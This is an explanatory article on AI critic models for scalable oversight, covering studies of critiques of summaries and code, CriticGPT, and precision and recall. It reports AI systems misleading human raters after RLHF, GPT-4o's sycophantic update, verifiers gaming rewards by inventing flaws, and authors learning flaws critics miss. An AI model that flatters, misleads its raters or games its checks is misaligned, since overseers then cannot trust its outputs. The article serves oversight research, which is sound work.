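# AI critics on real code and text as evidence for scalable oversight

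## What critic models are for, and what would show that they work on real tasks

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that takes a task and an answer to it and writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. The answer may be a summary, a program, a proposed change to a company's software or a scientific paper, and its author may be a person or another model. A human then judges the answer with the help of the comments, which is called assisted evaluation. It is part of scalable oversight, a field of research that seeks ways for humans to judge AI work correctly when they could not do so unaided.

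### Why human ratings need help

People judge a language model's outputs at two stages of its development. During training, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to produce more of what the reward model scores highly. Before release, staff and test users try the finished version and report what they think of it. At either stage, people who overlook a flaw will judge the output to be better than it is. In training, the model also earns reward for the flaw, so it becomes more likely to repeat it.

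Human raters with little time miss many errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 freelancers to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. They also hired ten computer science or electronics students to judge short Python programs, with ten minutes for each program and the option to write tests and run the code. The freelancers passed 41 to 47% of the wrong answers, and the students passed 29.6% of the wrong programs. Each reading question had only two choices, so random guessing would have passed half of the wrong answers, and the freelancers did barely better than that.

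Those figures describe the models before RLHF. After RLHF the rates rose to between 65 and 70% for the answers and 47.9% for the programs. This rise is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the paper's code and found that the training set-up cut the passages so short that some 86 to 88% of the reading examples no longer held the information needed to answer. The reward model never received the passage. When they repaired one set-up and also switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy to 72% and the sign of gaming disappeared. They did not repeat the human study. The pre-RLHF figures are still usable as a rough measure of how often people accept wrong output under time pressure, though they come from models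 that are now old and small.

OpenAI has described a similar failure in a commercial product. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on standard evaluations and the small group of users who tried it had liked it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company followed the users' judgement over the testers', then began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. It suspects that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

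A critic can replace a hard question about a whole program, "Is this program correct?", with a small one that has a definite answer, such as "Does line 14 crash when the list is empty?" A rater who would never have thought of the small question may be able to settle it in a minute. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the work that first tried trained critics on summaries, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) proposed training a model on an assisting task that humans can still evaluate, then using it to help them evaluate the harder task. The researchers hoped that a critic as clever as the answer's author would point out flaws in answers that exploit human habits by looking good at a glance.

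### Early tests on toy tasks

To test whether humans assisted by a critic judge correctly, the experimenter must know the right verdict, but the method is meant for work on which nobody knows it. Researchers got round this by using toy tasks, chosen for experimental convenience, where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not.

Much of the early work concerned debate, in which two sides argue for different answers before a human judge. Its inventors tried it in 2018 on the miniature problem of recognizing handwritten digits from a few pixels. Saunders and colleagues list several later trials in which humans debated film reviews, physics problems and reading comprehension questions, and they call the results generally mixed. Besides their work on summaries, they ran critics on four synthetic tasks: adding two six-digit numbers, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical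 formula, alphabetizing words, and answering several multiple-choice questions about a text. A complete critique for any of these tasks fits in a line that names the wrong digit, the clause of the formula that fails, the two words in the wrong order or the question with the wrong answer, and a short program can confirm it.

In other experiments, people could talk to a model. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts get the best results they can from the model, and experts come in only at the end, to grade those results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) first tested this design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using published answer keys instead of experts. Participants chatted freely with an assistant that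 often made mistakes, and there was no dedicated critic. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, whose best score on its own was 66%. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of some 5,000 words, they had five minutes per question, which was too short to read the story. They scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, whose best score on its own was 67%.

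On both tasks, participants working with the model did better than either the model alone or unaided participants. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task after the researchers dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided. Confidence also didn't track accuracy very closely. Among the assisted participants' pooled MMLU answers with the highest possible confidence, 19% were wrong, and participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they lacked the knowledge to check them.

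Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that unambiguous multiple-choice questions are a "relatively unrealistic setting". They told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody can do when the answer is really in doubt. Because such questions are common on the web, the model had also been trained to some extent for the task it was assisting with. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which introduced OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, calls debates over short stories that the judge has not read a "toy setting". It describes this setting as invaluable for early research but says it is time to move on. The judge's weakness in such a test is artificial, because half an hour with the story would remove the need for oversight, whereas a rater who does not know a Python library will not learn it just because the time limit is lifted.

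Sandwiching experiments have since moved closer to real work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has non-experts describe software they want while a model drafts the requirements document, then measures how close they come to what expert supervision would have achieved. It evaluates only the document, because judging a whole code base takes too much skill and implementation errors would obscure the result.

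### Four senses of "real"

In studies that claim to test critics on real work, "real" can mean any of four things, and a study may be real in one sense but not the others.

| Question | Artificial end | Real end |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the work? | Researchers or hired writers, for the test | People or models doing a job that somebody wanted done |
| Where did the flaw come from? | Someone put it there on purpose | The author made it without being asked to |
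| Who judges? | An answer key, or a stranger to the work | The person who answers for the work |
| What depends on the verdict? | A number in a results table | Whether the code ships, the paper appears or the model trains on the rating |

The CriticGPT test was realistic in some respects but not others. Nearly all of its material came from questions and answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, so the tasks were real, but contractors had inserted many of the bugs. The judges were paid contractors from the same pool as ChatGPT's raters. They had no stake in the programs, and no program was put into use based on their judgments.

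Whether a flaw was inserted or arose naturally causes the most trouble in practice. The experimenter knows what an inserted bug is and where it is, because someone recorded it. A natural bug, one that the code's author made unprompted, usually gets into a test set because a human has already caught it. McAleese and colleagues found that their natural bugs were easier for humans to spot than their inserted ones, which were on average more severe but unlike the errors that models make. Neither kind represents the flaws that matter most to oversight, which are natural and still unnoticed. A critic's score on previously detected bugs can therefore overstate its ability to find those flaws, and its score on inserted bugs can overstate or understate it.

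Stakes affect how people read a critic's comments, so a contractor with fifty minutes and instructions to be thorough reads a comment differently from an engineer with a release due that afternoon. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who built the code reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software, argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that deployment supplies outcome signals that grading after the fact cannot. However, nobody in deployment has an answer key to check the critic's comments against.

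### The argument as five conditions

The case for critics as a means of oversight needs all of the following to hold:

1. The critic finds natural flaws.
2. A human can check a comment more cheaply than search the work unaided.
3. The human who has the comments judges the work better.
4. Better judgement gives better outputs, or better models where the judgements serve as training data.
5. The gain lasts as the author comes to match or outgrow the critic, or trains against it.

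A critic helps only if it finds real flaws, a reader can confirm them, and the reader's judgment improves as a result. A critic might find real flaws that no available reader can confirm. A reader might also confirm every comment and still judge the work worse than he would have without the critic, because he stopped looking for flaws after the last comment. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a critic's verdict or its silence without the checking it needs. Trębacz and colleagues call it a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

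The step from better judgement to better models is the least tested because testing it costs the most. A proper experiment would train one model on critic-assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones, then compare the two. McAleese and colleagues say this was too expensive, so they assumed the link. They also say the link might fail because a critic may remove some human biases but add consistent ones of its own, and training picks up consistent biases in the ratings.

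Researchers can test only parts of the question of whether the gain will last. A critic's error rates depend on both the critic and the author model it checks, so a figure measured on last year's author cannot be assumed to hold for a new one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises anyone who relies on automated checks for safety to measure their error rates again whenever the model that produces the work changes. Training makes this harder, because an author model rewarded for getting past a critic earns the same reward for sound work as for work whose faults the critic cannot see, and it may learn to produce either. At OpenAI, the code generator and the code reviewer are one underlying model given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that this model has learned to game its own checks, but they acknowledge that no clean direct measurement of this exists.

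### Why a comment should be cheaper to check than a flaw is to find

The usual argument for the second condition comes from computer science, where many problems are hard to solve but a proposed solution is easy to check. The logical formula among the synthetic tasks is a textbook example, since finding values that satisfy it may take a long search, but anyone can plug in a given set of values and see whether a clause fails. Saunders and colleagues apply the same idea to criticism, on the premise that confirming a bug in code is easier than finding one.

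*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea more precise. It calls a domain witness-admitting if every wrong answer has a witness, meaning evidence that proves the error and that a person can verify from a local excerpt. A witness could be a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test, or a contradiction between two passages. A mathematician can often tell whether one step of a 50-page proof follows from the one before, even though nobody may be able to vouch for the whole proof. In the paper's scheme, critics look for errors in an answer, and humans judge only the specific errors the critics allege.

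The resulting guarantee is one-sided. A confirmed witness shows that the answer is wrong, but if these critics produce none that this judge confirms in the time allowed, the answer may still be wrong. This limit is important for oversight because the dangerous case is a bad answer that the critic does not flag. The scheme also assumes that the judge never accepts a false criticism. Saunders and colleagues doubted that their own raters met that standard, and warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

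Some tasks have no witnesses that a critic could present. Marro and colleagues name subjective evaluation, and claims that something exists where the proof does not construct it. Saunders and colleagues, under the heading "Evaluation is not always easier than generation", use the example of how to solve climate change, where criticizing any answer may lead into disputed economics and then into predictions about the climate. They also describe a model that can in some sense tell that an answer is bad but cannot put the reason into words, which leaves a critic with nothing to present.

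A related claim is that models check better than they produce, and evidence for this is easily confused with evidence about people. Comments are useful to a reader because people find it easier to confirm a comment than to search for a flaw. If models also check better than they produce, that would explain how a critic no stronger than the author could find anything to comment on, so this claim bears on conditions 1 and 5. Most of the recent measurements concern models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then grade the steps of their own solutions. All three graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, a grader that approved every step without reading it would be right about exactly the steps that were right and would tie with the solver, so only the margin above that score counts.

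Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one also depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates three versions of this gap that go by the same name: computational problems, where theory supports the asymmetry; facts, where recognising a name is easier than recalling it; and matters of taste, which are hard to measure objectively. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains how the gap can reverse. When a question has many correct answers, a solver needs to find only one and can pick an easy one, but a checker must be able to judge any answer submitted. For example, a solver asked for two graphs with different structures can draw one with three edges and one with four, but deciding whether two arbitrary large graphs differ in structure can be much harder. Programming tasks often have many correct answers too. *Judging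 Is Not Enumerating* (2026) treats easier verification as the usual finding but discusses a contrary result from software testing, in which models were better at writing the expected outcomes of tests than at telling which outcomes were correct.

When a critic's comment on code includes an input that makes the program fail, checking the comment seems clearly easier for a person than finding the bug, because the reader can run the program on that input. The advantage seems smaller when the comment alleges that a change will conflict with a component in a distant part of the codebase. The reader may have to learn how that component works before judging the claim, so the comment saves only part of the search.

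### Recall, precision and the trouble with rare bugs

Studies of critics often use four measures. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. Precision is the share of the critic's comments that report real flaws. The rest are false alarms, which the CriticGPT paper calls hallucinated bugs. The false-positive rate is the share of sound work that the critic flags. Wen and colleagues instead use this term for the share of wrong answers that a human approves. The acceptance rate is the share of comments after which the author changes the work.

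Recall, precision and acceptance rate differ in how hard they are to measure. Recall requires a complete list of the flaws, which doesn't exist for real work, so researchers plant bugs or use ones that have already been reported. Precision only requires a competent person to check each comment. Acceptance rate is easy to compute in any system that records changes, but it is the hardest to interpret. Authors may ignore correct comments when they are busy, and may accept wrong ones because a harmless edit is quicker than an argument. They also fix nitpicks, which are comments that are true but too trivial to be worth the reader's time.

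A critic can increase its recall by sacrificing precision, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug. McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. We therefore can't tell much from a critic's recall about whether anyone would want to use it, unless we also know how many false alarms it raises.

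Precision and the false-positive rate sound alike, but confusing them leads to large errors. In an invented example, a team makes 1,000 changes to its software, 100 of which contain a serious bug. The critic leaves at most one comment on a change, and when it flags a faulty change it points to the actual bug. It flags 60 of the 100 faulty changes and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Now suppose the team becomes more careful, or its code-writing model improves, so that only 20 changes in 1,000 are faulty, while the critic stays the same.

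| | 100 faulty changes in 1,000 | 20 faulty changes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Sound changes flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 40% | 11% |

The critic has not got worse by any measure of its own behaviour, and yet the reader's experience has changed completely. Before, two comments in five were worth acting on; now it is about one in nine. In general, if b is the share of work that is faulty, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

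precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

As b, the share of work that contains errors, shrinks, false alarms on sound work eventually far outnumber the errors the critic catches. This affects whether a critic's gains last, because a stronger author makes fewer errors, and a critic whose recall and false-positive rate stay the same will then become less useful to the person reading its critiques.

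### What a comment is worth

How low can precision go before the critic does harm? That depends on what mistakes cost. Trębacz and colleagues write the expected worth of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

P(correct) is the probability that a comment is right, which over many comments is the critic's precision. The reader spends effort checking every comment, before knowing whether it is right. The last term covers the further harm from a false alarm, such as a needless edit or a loss of trust in the tool.

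Suppose that catching a serious bug at review saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. For the team with 100 faulty changes in 1,000, the critic's precision is 40%, so the average comment saves 0.40 × 60 − 10 − 0.60 × 5 = 11 minutes. For the team with 20 faulty changes, precision is 11%, and the average comment wastes about 8 minutes (0.11 × 60 − 10 − 0.89 × 5). Under these assumptions, a critic breaks even at a precision of 23%. This one reaches that precision when about 48 changes in 1,000 are faulty, and if fewer are faulty, the team would save time by switching it off.

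Different values would change the result. If the bug would have leaked customer records, 60 minutes is far too low a value for catching it, and a precision of 11% may be well worth accepting. A comment about a typo in somebody's private research notebook, an example from Trębacz and colleagues, can have negative value even though it is true. They also distinguish the deployed reviewer from the automatic checks used while training a code-writing model. During training, catching as many mistakes as possible comes first and an over-sensitive checker is acceptable, but a deployed reviewer takes up the attention of people who can stop reading its comments. The expression counts only the comments a critic makes. It leaves out the bugs the critic doesn't report and the harm done when a reader takes its silence for approval.

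Many tests of critics use only faulty items, because planting a bug in every item is the efficient way to measure recall. The critic in the example would flag 600 of 1,000 such items. Its precision would be 100%, because there would be no sound items to flag by mistake, and each comment would appear to save 50 minutes. Even a test set split evenly between faulty and sound changes would give a precision of 86%. But on the careful team's 1,000 changes, the same critic would take up about 14.5 hours more of its readers' time than it saved.

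## Experiments on prose: model critiques of summaries

Two years before CriticGPT, Saunders and colleagues tried AI critics on summaries of short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, mostly news. In an Alignment Forum post, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, someone who used to work with the team thought this was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic domain, but did not yet find it a convincing demonstration that the approach would work in practice. The models date from 2022, so the figures are outdated. The study still matters because it tried to measure separately whether a model can detect a flaw and whether it can explain the flaw to a person.

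### One model for every job

In topic-based summarization, a model reads a passage and summarizes one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. In one example from the paper, a narrator describes a quiet king who never gives orders, and the last line names him as Minecraft Steve. The summary put the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game. The paper's labelers, contractors who wrote and judged the material, produced more than 6,000 questions with summaries for over 2,000 passages.

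The researchers trained a single model to imitate the labelers at several tasks: writing a summary, judging whether a summary has a flaw, writing a critique, judging whether a critique is valid and helpful, and rewriting a summary with or without a critique as a guide. The model answers the two judging tasks with "Yes" or "No", and the researchers computed a score by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". This gives a flaw score for a summary (the paper's term is critiqueability) and a helpfulness score for a critique.

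The researchers trained one model to both summarize and critique because a separate critic might miss a flaw only because it lacked knowledge the summarizer had. With joint training, they expected that any mistake the summarizer "knows about" would also be available to the critic.

### What the critiques did for human readers

For each question in the main experiment, the researchers gathered three summaries. Their best model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a planted, hard-to-spot flaw. Six other labelers who had not seen the passage each criticized one summary, so each summary had one reader with help and one without. The passages ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words). Labelers had no time limit and read as much of the passage as they needed. They wrote as many different critiques as they could think of, graded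 how severe each flaw was, and rated the summary from 1 to 7.

The assisted labelers also saw eight critiques (fewer if some were duplicates) by the same model that wrote the model summaries. The critiques were listed with their helpfulness scores, highest first, and labelers could click a button to copy any of them into their own list.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labelers found fault | 54% | 78% |
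| Mean rating of model summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Critiques that the misleading summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

Overall, assisted labelers found about 50% more critiques and took only slightly longer, about a minute for each extra critique. But most of the critiques on their lists came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those. In an earlier trial, labelers listed 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. We would expect this pattern if the critiques were good, but also if people tend to accept whatever plausible comments they are shown.

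The misleading summaries help to separate these explanations because the labelers who planted the flaws recorded them. In one published sample, the misleading summary described Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs as preventing crimes by "judges and ministry staff". The unassisted labeler complained that the summary left out some duties and overlooked the judges. The assisted labeler copied a model critique that identified the error. Over the whole set, labelers with assistance found a share of the planted flaws that was 18 percentage points higher. The margins in the table are one standard error, so the difference has a standard error of about 7 points if the two groups are treated as independent. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even with assistance, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

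The validity figures are the study's closest thing to a false-alarm check. The labelers who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each critique of their summaries was valid, and they accepted nearly the same share from both groups. This is limited evidence that the model's critiques did not simply persuade people to endorse bad criticism, because the judges came from the same pool as everyone else, they were judging criticism of their own writing, and the researchers assumed that the planted flaws were valid criticisms. Every summary in this test also had a flaw, so the test can't show how often a critic leads people to find fault with sound work.

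Assisted labelers also wrote more invalid critiques, because they wrote more critiques overall and the share judged valid stayed about the same. Dividing the valid critiques per summary by that share gives a total of about 0.85 critiques per summary for unassisted labelers and 1.35 for assisted labelers, of which about 0.23 and 0.39 were invalid. Assistance therefore added about one valid critique for every three summaries and one invalid critique for every six.

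For natural flaws, which matter more to oversight, the study has only the labelers' own counts. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their task offers no objective way to tell whether a summary or a critique is right. Two labelers comparing the same pair of critiques agreed on which was better only about 75% of the time. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor flaws, usually something the summary had left out, although assisted labelers also reported more major and critical flaws. The model's critiques could be trivial. In one randomly chosen sample, all five distinct critiques of a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights concerned the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and labelers marked three of the five as helpful.

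Lower ratings also don't show that people judged the summaries better. The researchers had first tried a more direct test, in which labelers compared summaries and were scored against the combined verdict of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. The researchers dropped this design because it needed too much labeling to show an effect. They counted critiques instead because they expected the effect of assistance to be easiest to measure that way. The study therefore gives good evidence that critics help people find planted flaws in prose, but hardly any that people with a critic reach more accurate verdicts.

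The task was also one that people can already do. A labeler needs about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and the critic learned from critiques by the same pool of labelers, so in effect it pointed out what a more careful colleague might have noticed. This would be useful in a rating operation where people get tired or hurry, but Saunders and colleagues warn that positive results on an easier task might not carry over to a harder one.

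### Larger models and their own mistakes

The researchers had five models of different capability critique their own summaries, which may be difficult because a model that understood its mistakes could have avoided them. Labelers found fault with more than 85% of the summaries by the weakest models and less than 70% of those by the strongest. Although the better models' summaries had fewer flaws to find, labelers rated the self-critiques of larger models as helpful more often, both across all summaries and among only those in which labelers had found a flaw themselves.

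If this trend continued, it would help meet the condition that critics keep up with stronger authors, but Saunders and colleagues had "no strong reason" to think it fundamental. The results on their synthetic tasks were less clear, and they did not know whether reinforcement learning would remove the trend. Human critiques were still helpful substantially more often than their best model's. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) later gave another reason for caution in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

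A second test was whether the model could use the critiques to improve its summaries. In one sample, a summary listed the three teams in a 1997 cricket tournament, the critique was that it should name the winner, and the rewritten version added that Sri Lanka had won. Labelers preferred the larger models' rewrites to the originals in roughly 60% of comparisons, but small models' summaries improved little or not at all.

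Critiques need to be compared with other uses of the same amount of computation. Rewriting a summary with a critique beat rewriting it without one only when the model first wrote several critiques and used the one with the best helpfulness score. But writing eight new summaries and keeping the one with the lowest flaw score takes about as much computation as writing eight critiques and choosing one, and it worked about as well. Producing eight rewrites without critiques and keeping the best may have worked better still. The results are noisy, but much of the benefit seems to come from making several attempts and choosing among them, which doesn't require the model to explain any flaw. The commentator on the Alignment Forum considered the 60% win rate suggestive but too small to be decisive evidence that the critiques were good.

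### Detecting a flaw without being able to explain it

A critic can only help a reader with flaws it can put into words. To find out how much gets lost at this step, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model by how well each one selects good answers:

1. **Generation.** The model writes one answer, and people rate its quality.
2. **Discrimination.** The model writes two answers and keeps the one with the lower flaw score. People rate the answer it kept.
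3. **Critique.** The model writes two answers and one critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less severe criticism is kept. An invalid critique counts as the least severe. People then rate the answer that survives.

This puts all three abilities on one scale. One measure was how often the selected answer beats an unselected one. A model that can't select would score 50%. A perfect selector would score 75%. Half the time the unselected answer is already the better of the two, so the result is a tie, which counts as half a win. The rest of the time the selector wins.

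On summaries, the researchers found that selecting answers by critique beat taking a single answer, but selecting by flaw score (discrimination) did better still. The model therefore has some information about quality that is missing from its critiques. The gap between the two methods stayed about the same as models got larger. Showing the human judge eight critiques instead of one narrowed the gap but didn't seem to close it.

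Another test avoided human quality ratings by using the pairs of honest and misleading summaries. The model had to pick the honest one, using either the flaw score it gave each summary or the highest helpfulness score among its critiques of each. The second method improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it never matched the first and seemed to level off.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". The measurements are consistent with this but don't establish it. As the paper points out, a discriminator might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's answers tend to have flaws. It would then predict that an answer is poor without having detected any specific flaw that a critic could report.

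Unlike on summaries, critique selected better answers than discrimination on two of the synthetic tasks, adding six-digit numbers and a multiple-choice reading quiz called RACE. A researcher who had tested only these two tasks would have concluded that a critic can convey everything its model can detect, and would have been wrong about summaries. This is direct evidence that toy tasks can mislead us about real ones, though not every toy task does. Discrimination did better than critique on the logical formulas, as it did on summaries, even though the formulas are as artificial as the sums.

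The reversal may also have come from the way critique was measured. In the third step, a model can flag a digit as wrong when it is unsure, and the checker will reject the claim if it is false, but the flaw score isn't corrected in this way. The checker was a program that never made mistakes on the synthetic tasks and a person who could be wrong on the summaries. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the perfect checker explains the negative gaps. If they are right, the synthetic tasks made critics look better by supplying a perfect judge, which real oversight doesn't have.

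Training an author model against a critic could favour answers whose flaws the critic can't explain. The researchers saw a possible early sign of this when they used critiques to select answers. Keeping the best of four answers improved quality over keeping the best of two. Keeping the best of eight may have been worse than keeping the best of four, but the data were noisy.

A model could be trained on the flaw score directly, without critiques, but the score is learned from human verdicts, which may be wrong on exactly the tasks where people need help. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common but undiscovered security vulnerability. People would label code containing it as safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels would learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the vulnerability in a way that people could confirm. Critiques could therefore, in principle, show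 people flaws that no discriminator trained on their labels would learn to detect, which is the main reason to keep working on critiques even where they lag behind.

### The gap in later models

The question has proved hard to settle. McAleese and colleagues tried to measure the same gap with CriticGPT, but they left the measurement to future work because their critics caught so many inserted bugs that their discriminator had missed. More recent studies have mostly examined the related question of whether models that reach the right verdict do so for the right reasons.

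Whether a right answer comes with sound reasoning seems to depend on the kind of task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares mathematics problems with the task of predicting which of two responses people preferred. In mathematics, models very rarely combined a right answer with faulty reasoning. When choosing between responses, they frequently picked the right one but wrote a flawed critique. The paper attributes the difference to the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem has so many that bad reasoning is unlikely to reach the right one, while a guess between two responses is right half the time. A right choice with a bad critique therefore doesn't prove that the model detected a flaw it couldn't express, because it may have guessed. The study also measured critiques by their similarity to human ones, so a valid objection that no human had raised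 could count as flawed.

Scores on critic benchmarks depend on what counts as a good critique. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark for treating a critique as good whenever its verdict on the answer was correct, which lets bad critiques pass. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a stricter method to test whether models notice that an answer cites a document that has since been replaced. It counts the fault as caught only if the model names the document and gives its replacement as the reason. A model that flags the same document for a content error gets no credit, because it has noticed a problem without correctly identifying it.

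Training that rewards only verdicts may be part of the problem. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to list the issues in a mathematical proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first its reward depended on how close the score came to an expert's, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. To fix this, they had mathematicians grade the lists of issues, trained a second model to predict those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before.

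So a model's explanations can improve while the accuracy of its verdicts stays the same, which suggests that at least some of the gap comes from what we reward. But the second model supplied both the training signal and the quality figures, so the improvement may partly reflect the verifier learning to write what that model scores highly. And an alleged gap in a proof is easier to check than a complaint that a summary has the wrong emphasis. Two other papers apply the same remedy to models that judge general responses. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) makes a high reward depend on both the right verdict and reasons that match human ones, and *R-Align* (2026) has another model compare the judge's reasons with a reference explanation.

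Better explanations can't help with flaws that a model doesn't detect, and models still miss many flaws in harder material. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can choose the sounder of two designs for a machine-learning experiment when one contains a critical flaw. Frontier models chose wrongly in many cases, and their choices depended partly on the order in which they saw the designs. They also favoured designs that were specific, transparent about procedure and conventional, even when those features contained the flaw. The test isolates one flaw at a time, so the paper treats its accuracy figures as optimistic estimates of models' reliability in real scientific oversight.

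## Experiments on code: critics trained on inserted bugs

Saunders and colleagues had no objective way to tell whether a criticism of a summary was right. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues moved the experiment to computer code, partly because it is easier to establish whether an alleged bug is real. They also chose code because OpenAI planned to build a model that would do alignment research, which involves a lot of programming.

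CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model trained with RLHF. It learned from contractors' ratings of critiques it had written, whereas the 2022 critic learned to imitate critiques by human labelers. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so CriticGPT's scores are of only historical interest. The study is still worth knowing in detail because the researchers trained the critic mostly on bugs that people had deliberately inserted into code, then tested it on bugs that had occurred naturally.

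### Hiding bugs in ChatGPT's answers

The researchers took questions and answers from ChatGPT's training data and kept the answers in which at least half of the lines were Python. They used only the largest block of code in each answer. The programs that contractors later tampered with averaged about 400 tokens (some 300 words), and CriticGPT saw one snippet at a time, with no access to other files. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this approach suited simpler tasks and was not fit to deploy.

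McAleese and colleagues saw several problems with training a critic on unmodified answers and asking contractors which critiques they preferred. Many answers contain no serious bug, so a critic can learn little from them. If an answer does contain one, the contractor may overlook it, and then he can't tell that a critique has missed it too. He may also be unable to check an obscure claim, or may prefer a critique for its style.

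The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into the code in each answer, then describe the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. In the paper's illustration, a user wants a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's answer uses `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and the contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`. The two results look identical when printed, but the tampered one contains the same list n times, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

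The contractor also had an existing critic review the tampered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. If the critic caught the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to write a subtler one. This filter is loose, because a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time still passes in about half of cases (1 − 0.8³ = 49%), and the researchers didn't enforce the rule strictly. They still found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the critics and for themselves. They updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to fool ChatGPT and many others to fool an early version of CriticGPT.

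The training data also included answers that nobody had tampered with. The totals and averages in the paper's table of text lengths imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, a smaller share of tampered data than the "large majority" McAleese and colleagues describe. Critics trained only on the unmodified answers did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, at least according to GPT-4, which stood in for human raters in this test. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed too often about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

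### Turning ratings into a critic

After inserting a bug into an answer, the contractor compared four critiques of it, three written by models and one that was his own description of the bug. He scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the inserted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a "fake problem", how concise it was, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, so in the later evaluations they did not rate critiques they had written. The raters never knew whether a critique came from a person or a model.

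The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall scores. They used its predictions to train the critic with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a model in small steps. ChatGPT and CriticGPT started from the same pre-trained model, and CriticGPT received less training after that.

The critic that came out of this was cautious. It made few comments and most of them were sound, but it left out real bugs. To get longer critiques, the researchers added a procedure that they call Force Sampling Beam Search. Each comment in a critique follows a quotation from the code, and each quotation opens with a fixed marker. The procedure inserts that marker itself, so the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it:

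1. Insert the marker at the start of the critique and have the critic write four different continuations.
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Insert the marker at the end of each of these two and have the critic write four continuations of each. Score all eight and keep the best two.
4. Repeat step 3 twice more.

The opening round produces 4 critiques and each of the three later rounds produces 8, for a total of 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28 candidates. The procedure then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

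reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

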